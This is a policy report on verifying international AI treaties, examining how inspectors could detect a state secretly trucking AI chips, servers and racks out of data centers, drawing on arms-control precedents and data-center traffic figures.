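# Detecting the removal of AI chips, servers and racks from data centers under treaty inspection

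## What would be removed, and why would it matter?

Training and running advanced artificial intelligence takes large numbers of specialised chips, so researchers who want an international limit on AI development often propose limiting the chips, with inspectors checking compliance. A state that wanted to cheat could load hardware onto trucks before the inspectors arrived, or while they waited at the gate. The inspectors would then have to detect the removal using vehicle searches, cargo images, weight and heat measurements, serial numbers, seals and camera footage, amid the ordinary traffic of a large industrial site. Arms control inspectors and customs officers have worked on similar problems for decades, but nobody appears to have published a trial of their methods at an AI data center.

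In this report, an accelerator is a chip for AI computation, such as a data center GPU (graphics processing unit), together with its memory and circuit board. A server is a chassis that holds several accelerators, often eight, along with ordinary processors, networking and power supplies. A rack is a cabinet of servers, though in recent designs the whole cabinet works as one machine with dozens of accelerators.

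### Why proposed agreements count chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed proposals. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards the development of superintelligence as a threat to human survival, and contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt that development. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that make up a training run, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

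Inspectors cannot observe computation directly. According to the proposal, limits on it are still verifiable because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them. A coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor how owners use them. Outside monitored facilities, no one could gather more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s, a common data center accelerator from 2022). Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

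Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer that a treaty track chips rather than look for data centers, even though data centers are large and hard to move. They argue that covert data centers may be difficult to find, while the chip supply chain is narrow and easier to watch. They also expect developers to get better at distributed training, in which several sites work on one model. For example, sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run without any one building standing out.

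Counting chips is a weak way to limit AI because algorithms improve, so the same number of chips produces a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues accept this and add restrictions on research to their draft. But research is much harder to monitor than hardware, and so is the work that chips do. Scher and Thiergart think that many methods of telling from outside what a chip is computing would fail against a state determined to deceive. They say states could start physical inspections at once, provided they grant access, with inspectors counting chips and installing cameras to make sure declared chips stay where they are.

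### What agreements provide for in late 2026

No agreement in force in early December 2026 appears to give one state the right to inspect a data center in another. The United States and China set up a dialogue on AI in September, in which they will exchange views on risks and benefits and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to the official texts in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected them to share practices for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced an understanding that humans would always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports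 that the written statements from the talks omit this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. President Trump also promised "joint guardrails" with China but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

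The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is domestic and voluntary. Its four layers are internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and a board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies have agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditor will examine how a company monitors its models. The reported terms don't cover the location of the hardware or give foreign governments access to it.

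Governments already control chips, but each acts alone and at the border. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under American export licences, and in November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

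### Why a state might move chips and not just switch them off

Scher and colleagues include challenge inspections among their ways of finding undeclared chips. In a challenge inspection, one state demands at short notice to inspect a suspected site in another state. The inspected state has some warning and must decide how to use it.

Switching the machines off would cut power draw and cool the halls, which would hide what the machines were doing. But under a rule like the 16-chip limit, the chips' presence outside a monitored facility breaks the treaty whether or not they are running, so inspectors who find a hall of switched-off servers have found the violation. The inspected state would then probably have to place the hardware under monitoring or give it up, whereas hardware that has been removed can be used again elsewhere.

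An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, and a well-run cluster might sustain half of that. At this rate, 1,000 H100s would reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days. Sixteen would take about four years, but they would reach the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring begins in about two weeks. A state that kept even a small part of a large stock could therefore break the treaty's central rule within a month of setting the chips up again.

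Moving the hardware has other drawbacks. The receiving site must have enough electricity and, for the newest racks, liquid cooling. The hardware does no computation in transit, some of it breaks, and drivers and technicians learn things they may later reveal. Scher and Thiergart put some weight on interviews and whistleblower programmes for this sort of reason. A state might prefer to delay the inspectors, or to refuse them and accept the suspicion. Removal looks most attractive when the state can move a modest share of the hardware to a site it has already prepared. Distributed training makes such sites easier to find, since none of them has to be large.

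### What the hardware weighs and how much fits in a truck

The table gives rounded figures from specifications published by Nvidia and its server partners for a plug-in card with one H100, the DGX B200 server and the GB200 NVL72 rack. The H100 card is older than the other two products, but it is the draft treaty's counting unit.

| Unit | Size (cm) | Mass | Maximum power | Accelerators | Units per truck (calculation) | Accelerators per truck (calculation) |
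|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single accelerator (H100 card) | 27 × 11 × 4 | 1.2 kg | 0.35 kW | 1 | about 8,000 | about 8,000 |
| Eight-accelerator server (DGX B200) | 90 × 48 × 44 | 142 kg | 14 kW | 8 | about 60 | about 480 |
| Full rack (GB200 NVL72) | 107 × 60 × 224 | about 1,360 kg | about 120 kW | 72 | about 12 | about 860 |

The truck in this calculation has a 13.6-metre trailer and can carry 20 tonnes. Each card weighs 2.5 kg with its packaging, each server takes one pallet, with pallets stacked two high, and each rack weighs 1.6 tonnes in its crate. Other assumptions would change the numbers, perhaps by a factor of two for servers, which fill the floor space long before they reach the weight limit.

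Removing a rack takes a truck, a loading dock or ramp, and lifting gear. Several people or a small lift can load a server into a van. One person can carry a single accelerator, and a hundred packaged accelerators weigh about 250 kg (calculation), which an estate car can carry. Inspectors who watch only for heavy trucks would therefore be much more likely to detect the removal of racks than of individual accelerators.

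However, the smallest units are the least useful on arrival. The accelerators in an eight-accelerator server are mostly modules that plug into a special baseboard, and they cannot compute anything without a matching server at the destination. These modules are similar in footprint to the card, and heavier with a heat sink. In the GB200 rack, each board carries two accelerators and a processor. A technician can slide the boards out in trays of four accelerators, but the trays need the rack's own switches, power supply and cooling to work together again. A state that takes hardware apart can transport it more easily, but it needs skilled labour at both ends and spare equipment at the destination.

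### An example site

The example site is a data center with 100,000 accelerators, in either 12,500 eight-accelerator servers or about 1,390 racks of 72. Based on the figures above, its computing hardware would weigh about 1,800 to 1,900 tonnes and draw 165 to 180 megawatts at full load, excluding cooling (calculation). The report uses this site to express every detection method in the same units. The next table, also a calculation, shows what different removals from it would involve.

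| Removed from the example site | As servers | As racks | As single accelerators, packed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 accelerators (1%) | 125 servers, 3 trucks | 14 racks, 2 trucks | 2.5 tonnes, 1 truck or a few vans |
| 5,000 accelerators (5%) | 625 servers, 11 trucks | 70 racks, 6 trucks | 12.5 tonnes, 1 truck |
| All 100,000 | 12,500 servers, about 210 trucks | 1,390 racks, about 116 trucks | 250 tonnes, 13 trucks |

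Removing all of a site's AI hardware would take a convoy of trucks, unless technicians dismantled every server and took only the chips. Removing 1% would take two or three trucks, and a large site may get that many in a morning. The inspectors' chances of detecting such a small removal therefore depend a good deal on how many trucks the site normally gets.

The smallest removal that inspectors need to detect depends on the treaty. If the concern is a site with 5,000 chips that joins a distributed run, they are looking for several truckloads of servers or racks. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is far stricter. Measured by 16-bit speed, one B200 accelerator equals a little more than two H100s, so a single DGX B200 server comes to about 18 H100-equivalents (calculation) and exceeds the limit by itself. Inspectors could not be sure of finding one server in 12,500 by checking departing vehicles,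 so a treaty with so low a limit would have to rely on continuous monitoring inside the building.

### The gate and the count

Inspectors at a data center can check whether hardware has passed through the gate and whether any is missing inside. These checks rely on different evidence and fail in different circumstances.

Inspectors stand at the exits of the perimeter, the agreed boundary of the inspected site, and log, film and check the vehicles that leave. They need no earlier knowledge of the site, so this works even at a site the inspected state never declared. But it covers only the hours when they are in position. They miss anything that left before they arrived, unless a camera or satellite happened to record it, so the deadlines in the treaty matter as much as the equipment at the gate.

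Inspectors can identify missing hardware by comparing what is in the halls with a baseline inventory, a verified list of what was on site at an earlier date. This reveals a shortfall regardless of how or when the hardware left, as long as the count is honest and no real servers have been replaced with dummies (non-working replicas). A declared data center would have a baseline inventory, but a suspected secret site would not, so inspectors there could only infer removals from traces such as empty rack positions or an electricity supply far larger than the remaining machines could use.

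Managed access constrains both kinds of work. It means access on negotiated terms that let the inspected state protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. An AI data center holds many such secrets, including customers' data, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and perhaps military work. The inspected state will want to keep inspectors out of some vehicles and rooms, and it will give the same reasons whether or not it is hiding a violation.

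Inspectors who have both kinds of evidence can compare them. Suppose the baseline inventory of the example site lists 1,390 racks, the inspectors count 1,340, and the exit log shows that 20 left lawfully for repair. That leaves 30 racks, or 2,160 accelerators, unexplained (calculation). They left before the log began, by an unwatched route, or in a vehicle that passed a check.

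## What may inspectors do at the exits?

An exit log like the one in that example requires a treaty that obliges the inspected state to accept it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997, has some of the most detailed rules of this kind. Part X of its Verification Annex sets out hour by hour how a challenge inspection runs and how inspectors may deal with vehicles that leave the site. The text is in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

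No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection under the Convention. Drawing on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) that challenge inspections "historically go uninvoked" when the violator has a great power as its patron. Part X therefore shows what inspection rules almost every government has been willing to accept, but not whether those rules would catch a violator.

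### The first 48 hours

The inspected state learns the location of the site at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due at the point of entry, the airport or other place where they enter the country (paragraphs 10 and 11). The later deadlines run from their arrival there and are shorter for sites the state has already declared to the OPCW.

| Step | Deadline at an undeclared site | Deadline at a declared site | Time since notice, undeclared site (calculation) |
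|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected state learns the location | at least 12 hours before arrival | at least 12 hours before arrival | 0 |
| Inspectors land at the point of entry | 0 | 0 | 12 hours |
| Inspected state starts recording exits | 12 hours after arrival | 12 hours after arrival | 24 hours |
| Inspectors reach the perimeter and start exit monitoring | 36 hours after arrival | 24 hours after arrival | 48 hours |
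| Inspectors get access inside | 108 hours after arrival | about 27 hours after arrival (calculation) | 120 hours |

The last column assumes the shortest notice the rules allow. The 27 hours include time for the briefing, which may delay inspectors by no more than three hours after they reach the perimeter of most declared sites (paragraph 43).

If a state receives the minimum notice, nobody has to record what leaves the site for the first 24 hours. For up to 24 hours after that, the state can keep the record itself, using traffic logs, photographs or video (paragraph 24). It may choose to let members of the inspection team do the recording. The inspected state drives the inspectors to the site, and they may use positioning equipment to check that it is the right one (paragraph 22).

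A log kept by the suspected party is weak evidence, but it has some value. A false entry has to match the site's gate records and what guards and drivers remember, and the inspected state must brief the inspectors on which staff and records are available to them (paragraph 33). If a satellite or roadside camera recorded a truck missing from the log, the omission would probably harm the state more than the truck's departure.

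Access inside can take a long time because the two sides may spend up to 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site negotiating where the perimeter runs (paragraph 21). This delay is a serious concession in a chemical inspection, because a state can destroy an agent on the spot and try to wash away the traces. But a state that destroys its accelerators loses the hardware the treaty was meant to limit, and any it keeps must either stay inside the perimeter or cross it. Inspectors start monitoring the exits as soon as they arrive, even if the negotiations are still going on (paragraph 25), so for AI hardware the first 48 hours after notice matter far more than the next 72. How much a site could ship in those first 48 hours depends on its docks, crews and trucks.

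### Trucks, private cars and people

At the perimeter, inspectors may identify the vehicle exits, keep traffic logs, and photograph and film vehicles as they leave (paragraph 26). They may go to any other part of the boundary, under escort, to check that nothing is leaving there. Their right to look inside a vehicle is weaker because it applies only under managed access (paragraph 29). The inspected state can decline to open a truck or a container on it. If it does, it must make "every reasonable effort" to demonstrate that the vehicle has nothing to do with the suspected violation.

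For chemicals, an inspector can take a sample and test it only for the presence or absence of listed substances, which reveals little else about the shipment (paragraph 48(e)). This would not work for accelerators, which leave no residue to sample. Part X also mentions looking into an enclosed space from its entrance (paragraph 50), but an inspector at the rear doors of a loaded truck would see crates and wrapped pallets.

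Sarin has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, while the same cluster of GPUs can train medical models and cyberweapons. An inspector who finds nerve agent on a truck has very probably found a violation, but a driver carrying forty servers may have valid papers for taking them to a repair centre. Whether the removal is a violation depends on where the hardware is going and whether anyone authorised the trip, and inspectors cannot determine either at the gate.

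The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require states to announce any planned transfer of AI chips to the treaty's technical body at least 14 days ahead. The body would have to approve the transfer and could send inspectors to watch. Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until the body had certified their destruction. Moving accelerators without an approved notice would itself violate the treaty, so inspectors would only need to establish that a truck had accelerators on board. However, the draft allows emergency transfers for safety or security reasons, with notice "as soon as practicable", and a state could falsely claim an emergency after learning of an inspection. It would be safer to forbid computing hardware from leaving the site, except under inspectors' supervision, from the moment the state is notified of an inspection until the inspectors leave.

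Under paragraph 31, exit monitoring may not "unreasonably hamper or delay" the site's normal operation. A freeze like this conflicts less with that rule at a data center than at a chemical plant, which has to ship its product by road. A data center delivers its product over fibre-optic cable, and most of its hardware stays in place for years. Customers would hardly notice if no server left the building for a week, though the freeze might affect repair contractors.

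The exemptions in paragraph 30 are harder to accept. Inspectors have no right to check people or vehicles entering the site, or people and private passenger cars leaving it. This probably matters little for chemical weapons, since a militarily useful stock weighs many tonnes and is dangerous to carry. Accelerators are small, valuable and safe to handle. At 100 packed accelerators per car, 5% of the example site's accelerators would make up 50 car loads (calculation). A complete eight-accelerator server also fits in a large estate car, and a single server may be enough to break the draft treaty's 16-chip limit. The exemption is irrelevant only for full racks, which are too big for a car.

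Inspectors can still film the cars, which are exempt from inspection but not from the traffic log. The log would show an unusual number of departures at an unusual hour, but not what the cars were carrying. Negotiators could close much of this gap without having foreign officials search anyone. The site could ask its staff to park outside the perimeter during the inspection, and its own guards could check bags at the door while inspectors watched. This would inconvenience staff about as much as airport security does.

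Because incoming traffic is exempt from inspection, a state could bring in dummy servers to fill the gaps left by earlier removals. Inspectors who may not look into arriving trucks also don't know what a truck held before it was loaded, so they learn less from measuring it later.

### The ground outside the fence

Inspectors may monitor exits only in a band no more than 50 metres wide around the outside of the perimeter (paragraph 28). The perimeter must run at least 10 metres outside any building, and outside any security fence that the requesting state wants to include (paragraph 8). Unless the loading docks face them, inspectors at a data center would see a departing truck only after it was loaded and its doors were shut. A checkpoint with a queue and a weighbridge would have to fit within the band, which is about as wide as three articulated lorries are long (calculation). Some sites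 have gates that open straight onto a public road, where there may be no room for a checkpoint.

Outside the perimeter, inspectors may enter a building within the band only if the inspected state agrees (paragraph 37), and they have no rights in a warehouse further away. The requesting state therefore has to draw its perimeter widely enough to include any storage next door, working from maps and satellite images before anyone has visited. If the inspected state rejects this perimeter, it must propose one that contains the whole requested area (paragraph 17), so it cannot easily shrink a wide first request.

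The rules on equipment are the part of Part X that would most restrict a search for chips. Sensors, random checks and sample analysis at the exits all need the agreement of the inspected state (paragraph 27). Inspectors have a right to use monitoring instruments at the perimeter, but only under the Annex's general rules on approved equipment (paragraph 36). Applied to AI hardware, this would leave the use of weighbridges, cargo scanners and thermal cameras to be negotiated on site, and a state with something to hide would be the most likely to refuse. A state that restricts access must offer other means of clearing up the suspicion (paragraph 42), but it can choose means that suit it.

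An AI treaty can avoid this argument if, before any inspection takes place, its annex lists the permitted instruments, their settings and the information each may record. A scanner that both sides have already examined and agreed to is much harder to refuse during an inspection. Negotiators would have to update the list often. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the Convention's 1997 protocols largely still hold because chemical weapons have changed little, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. The size and weight of racks have changed quickly too.

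### Computers under a shroud

Inspectors who reach the halls also work under managed access, and paragraph 48 lists what the inspected state may do to protect its secrets. The state may clear papers off desks, log off computers, switch off displays, and ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings instead of visiting all of them. It may also shroud sensitive equipment, "such as computer or electronic systems" (paragraph 48(c)).

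An inspector looking for reactors and storage tanks in a chemical plant loses little if a sheet covers the control room screens, but an inspector in a data center needs to count the computers themselves. If negotiators copied paragraph 48(c) into an AI treaty unchanged, a state could claim the right to cover every rack in the hall, and inspectors could not tell working servers from dummy servers or empty cabinets.

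The inspecting side would reply that the right protects only installations and information "not related to chemical weapons". In a treaty on AI hardware, the equivalent wording would leave accelerators unprotected. Under paragraph 41, a state may not use managed access to conceal a violation. It must also make every reasonable effort to show that a shrouded object is unrelated to the suspected violation (paragraph 49), for example by lifting part of the cover, although the state decides how much to lift (paragraph 50). Paragraph 49 also applies to vehicles and containers, so covered cargo at the gate would raise the same dispute.

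A server contains both the accelerators, which the treaty covers, and customer data and model weights, which inspectors have no need to see. An AI treaty would have to set explicit, separate rules for the hardware and the information. For instance, the inspected state could keep the right to log off machines and cover screens, but give up the right to cover the accelerators, their casings and their serial numbers. Logging off doesn't interfere with a visual count, but it rules out electronic checks of a chip's identity, which require the machine to be running.

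Companies will press for broad protection of confidential information, whatever the drafters intend. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared for its trade secrets. The paper proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, and within them perhaps only randomly chosen chips or racks. Random selection would protect a good deal of confidential information and still make cheating risky, provided the inspectors choose the sample. Limiting inspections to the largest clusters is less attractive, because hardware that leaves a large site can go to a small one.

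Scher and colleagues suggest reducing the conflict by asking states to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers. Sites would then hold fewer secrets unrelated to the treaty, and fewer departing non-AI servers would need explaining. They concede that the two often share buildings today and that separating them might cause more trouble than it saves.

### Permanent gates at missile plants

Under Part X, exit monitoring may last only as long as the inspection does (paragraph 31), which is at most 84 hours after access begins unless the inspected state agrees to extend it. Hardware that stayed hidden on the site until then could leave the next day. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of ground-launched missiles, allowed much longer monitoring. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, thirty American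 inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried the banned SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah.

Because inspectors already lived at the gate, the inspected state had no notice period to exploit and did not have to keep its own log. Scher and colleagues write that under the treaty, inspectors could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile, and in some cases could X-ray it. The inspectors had no general access to the plants. The size threshold made the arrangement acceptable to both sides. An SS-20 was about 16 metres long and weighed over 30 tonnes, so inspectors could ignore cars, vans and most ordinary lorries without missing a complete missile, and the factory could keep its smaller shipments private.

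A size threshold for AI hardware would depend on which removals the treaty is meant to detect. If only full racks matter, inspectors could check only vehicles with room for a cabinet 2.2 metres tall that weighs well over a tonne. That would exclude private cars and small vans, so the exemption in paragraph 30 of the Chemical Weapons Convention would be nearly harmless. If eight-accelerator servers matter, the threshold falls to a box 90 centimetres long, which most cars can carry. If single accelerators matter, it falls to the size of a handbag, which is too small for a threshold to be useful. A threshold could therefore work at a site equipped entirely with the newest racks, provided inspectors have another way to notice technicians taking the racks apart. At a site full of ordinary servers, it would let through most of the removals the treaty is meant to stop.

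Data centers also differ from missile factories in how hardware moves through them. A factory sends out what it makes, and at Votkinsk the inspectors had to decide whether each large object was a banned type. At a data center, hardware arrives, stays for years and leaves for many lawful reasons. A chip fabrication plant is much more like Votkinsk, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends continuous monitoring of the gates at these plants to catch undeclared shipments on their way out. For data centers, it proposes "diversion detection inspections", in which inspectors name a random sample of the chips on the site's register and the operator has to produce them.

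Keeping a resident team at every site would take a lot of inspectors. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Thirty inspectors at each would come to 15,000 people (calculation), whereas the OPCW has roughly 100 inspectors in the field, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Many of those 500 sites hold few AI chips, or did at the time of the estimate, and teams of the same size at the twenty largest AI sites would need only 600 people (calculation). The draft by Scher and colleagues would help limit the number of inspectors, since it obliges states to consolidate their chips in fewer places if the technical body asks.

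Inspectors may be easier to recruit for the gates than for other posts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues worry that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year while senior machine learning engineers may earn $500,000 or more. Gate inspectors need to be able to read a shipping document and recognise a server, and customs services already employ people who could learn to do both.

### Gates in proposals for AI treaties

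Scher and Thiergart apply the missile-plant model to data centers most directly. The appendix to their report describes a system in which materials, especially AI chips, enter and leave a data center through portals that the parties monitor jointly. They rate its feasibility as high, estimate that it would take less than two years to set up, and cite the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) as a precedent. They think the fences and cameras that data centers already have would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them.

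The portals in Scher and Thiergart's entry cover incoming traffic, which the Chemical Weapons Convention does not. But the portals' stated aim is to prevent chip theft, and fences and cameras work against thieves because the site's owner wants them to. When the state itself is moving the hardware, the guards and the people who maintain the cameras work for the suspect. The existing equipment then provides little assurance, and the result depends on what the foreign monitors can see and check independently. The short entry does not settle which vehicles the monitors may open or how they would treat staff cars. Scher and Thiergart's rating is an informed judgement and does not rest on a trial.

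The draft treaty of November 2025 goes further than Part X on challenge inspections. The inspected state must give access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, compared with up to 120 hours after notice under the Convention. During those 24 hours, other states may keep the site under surveillance, and officials from a party to the treaty may inspect "any people or vehicles leaving the site". The article does not exempt private cars or staff on foot, and it has no equivalent of the 50-metre band. On paper, this removes most of the gaps described above.

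The right to search vehicles from the first hour would work in practice only if inspectors could reach the gate quickly. The draft provides for continuous verification at declared AI sites, possibly with inspectors in person, so some might already be in the country and could drive to a suspected site nearby. It also suggests that every declared site should be within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights, but an undeclared site could be anywhere.

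The right to search people would also meet legal and political resistance. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes account of a state's constitutional obligations on searches and seizures (paragraph 41). Article X of the draft tells inspectors to protect sensitive information but has no comparable clause. American courts might closely scrutinize searches of a private company's employees by foreign officials, who could also be nationals of a rival power. Under the Convention, no national of the requesting or the inspected state may belong to the inspection team (paragraph 2). The draft lets both states approve the inspectors who enter the site, but does not require their approval for the officials who search people and vehicles leaving it.

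Other papers give physical checks a smaller role. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would let states request challenge inspections, modelled on the OPCW's, at facilities they suspect of exceeding limits on computing power, alongside audits and reports sent by the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers stationing inspectors permanently at certain facilities, mainly to catch tampering with the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now but labour-intensive, and holds that it cannot provide continuous monitoring. Resident inspectors at Votkinsk did monitor continuously for thirteen years, though only at one factory.

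*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most sceptical assessment. It proposes six main methods meant to hold up against a state determined to conceal a violation, including security features in chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and whistleblower programmes. Cameras against chip diversion and inspections to find undeclared clusters are in a supplementary group of methods that are too limited in scope or that a violator could clearly get around. That is also a fair judgement of gate monitoring if it has to prove compliance by itself. But Baker and colleagues also point out that evading a weak check may expose a violator to a stronger one. A state that avoids the monitored gate needs another route and more people to run it, any of whom might reveal the violation.

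They also list design checks as a supplementary method. Nuclear inspectors check a facility's design, partly through visits during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms or piping. The same checks at a new data center would give inspectors at the exits a verified plan of its doors, docks and tunnels. Under Part X, by contrast, the inspected state supplies the site map after the inspectors have arrived (paragraph 33).

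*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is mainly about checking what the chips compute. They conclude that states cannot verify rules on data center computation today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort, with special verification hardware installed in the data centers. Until then, a treaty would have to rely on simpler physical controls, and gate checks are among the few that inspectors already know how to run. Harack and colleagues also assume, deliberately pessimistically, that distributed training will lose little efficiency. If they are right, developers could spread training across more sites, and inspectors would have more gates to watch.

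Inspectors can do none of this if the inspection is blocked. The draft treaty requires consensus in its Executive Council for every challenge inspection, and the Council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Council members would also learn of the suspicion while discussing it, before the 24 hours began. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Even so, no state seems to have asked for one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that anomalies in the monitoring of computing power should trigger some inspections automatically, without a decision by governments. The inspected state would then get no warning from a Council debate before the notice arrived.

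## How much hardware enters and leaves a large site on a normal day?

Inspectors at the exits can recognise a removal only if they know the site's normal traffic, which changes over a data center's life. Builders and suppliers bring in material for a year or more. Once the site is running, little freight enters or leaves until the operator replaces the hardware some years later, either gradually or all at once.

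### Construction and fitting-out

A data center usually has its heaviest traffic before it opens, according to Kittelson's *Why Data Centers Don't Fit Standard Traffic Assumptions*, a guide from an American transport consultancy. Construction crews often travel outside commuter hours, so a truck that leaves before dawn is not suspicious in itself. For a planned data center in Melbourne, Sun and Farmakidis (2026), in *Brooklyn Data Centre Traffic Impact Assessment*, expect vehicles 40 to 48 metres long to deliver substation equipment and other large components. Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, describe electrical rooms that arrive already wired, and sometimes whole data halls that arrive by truck. These halls could also be removed by truck, so inspectors would have to look inside large prefabricated units as well as cargo trailers.

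Trucks carrying accelerators make up a small part of this traffic. OpenAI and Oracle planned to install 16,000 Nvidia GB200 accelerators in Abilene, Texas, by the end of summer 2025 and 64,000 by the end of 2026, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene*. The first racks arrived in June 2025, according to Converge Digest's *Crusoe energizes Abilene data center online with Oracle and NVIDIA GB200 racks*. At 72 accelerators per rack, the plan works out to about 15 racks a week during the first summer and 10 a week after that, or one or two truckloads a week (calculation). These rates come from planned totals, not delivery records, and would double if the plan counted two-accelerator boards rather than single accelerators. Filling the example site in six months would take about 53 racks a week, or four or five truckloads (calculation).

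During fitting-out, trucks arrive full and most leave empty. Some carry hardware that failed its first tests back to the supplier, and others take away crates and building waste. An inspector can check an empty trailer by looking through its rear doors, and outbound loads of servers are rare enough to justify a full search of each one.

New hardware increasingly arrives ready to run. The racks that Dell delivered to the cloud company CoreWeave each held 72 accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's newest top-tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time*. In NVIDIA's *How Dell Technologies Is Building the Engines of AI Factories*, Dell says it can build, test and ship a rack, test it again at the customer's site and hand it over within 24 hours. This is a supplier's claim about new equipment, but it suggests that a rack removed from one site could be working within days at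 another site already prepared for it.

Large campuses can be under construction and in operation at the same time. At Abilene, the first two of eight planned buildings had power within a year of the groundbreaking in June 2024. Inspectors monitoring a perimeter around such a campus would have to watch both running servers and construction traffic. Their job would be easier if the operator fenced off the finished buildings and gave the builders a separate gate.

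### Ten trucks a day

Few trucks visit a data center once construction is finished. The Melbourne site would have a capacity of 250 megavolt-amperes, roughly what the example site would need with its cooling. Sun and Farmakidis expect 10 heavy vehicles and 172 light ones to leave it on a normal day, and the same numbers to arrive. About 90 heavy vehicles leave the warehouse that now occupies the land on a weekday.

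The figure of ten trucks is an estimate. Sun and Farmakidis assumed that a peak hour accounts for a fifth of the day's heavy traffic, based their assumptions on comparable data centers, and left out the initial installation of servers. An AI site with frequent repairs might have more freight, though probably far less than a warehouse.

If ten heavy trucks leave the example site on a normal day, the two or three needed to remove 1,000 accelerators could pass as a busy day. Emptying the whole site in the 48 hours between notice and the inspectors' arrival at the perimeter would take 58 to 105 trucks a day (calculation), or six to ten times the normal number. A satellite or roadside camera would have a good chance of recording that much traffic. A site with few docks might not be able to load that many trucks. The City of Monterey Park's *1977 Saturn Data Center Appendix A 1 Air Quality Analysis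 Memorandum* describes a planned Californian data center with two loading dock areas and two gated driveways.

Light vehicles are harder to account for. Removing 5% of the example site's accelerators would take fifty car loads. That is less than a third of the 172 light-vehicle departures that Sun and Farmakidis expect on a normal day (calculation), so the loads could pass unnoticed if the treaty exempted private cars.

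### Repairs

Some failed accelerators go back to the manufacturer, which is the most regular lawful reason for accelerators to leave a running site.

*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs its machines. Monitoring software takes a faulty machine out of service, and tests lasting many hours show whether it is healthy. If it fails, a diagnostic system identifies the suspect parts, a technician works on them, and the machine is tested again. Each machine has over 100 replaceable parts. Technicians can fix many faults by reseating a part (unplugging it and plugging it back in), so nothing leaves the building.

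Wen and colleagues cite an average of one failure every 15 to 18 minutes in clusters of 100,000 GPUs, which comes to 80 to 96 failures a day at the example site (calculation). Most of these failures don't lead to a shipment. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that hardware accounted for 41% of fault tickets at a ByteDance cluster of over 1,000 GPUs, and that most of the rest were software faults. Only GPUs with a confirmed fault are repaired or returned to the manufacturer. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) reports that reseating fixed 39% to 63% of the network card faults where Meta's engineers tried it, and that only 3% to 7% of repairs ended in a swap. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 GPUs at an Illinois supercomputer over 855 days. Most of the errors it describes called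 for a reset or a reboot, and staff replaced GPUs whose built-in memory repair kept failing.

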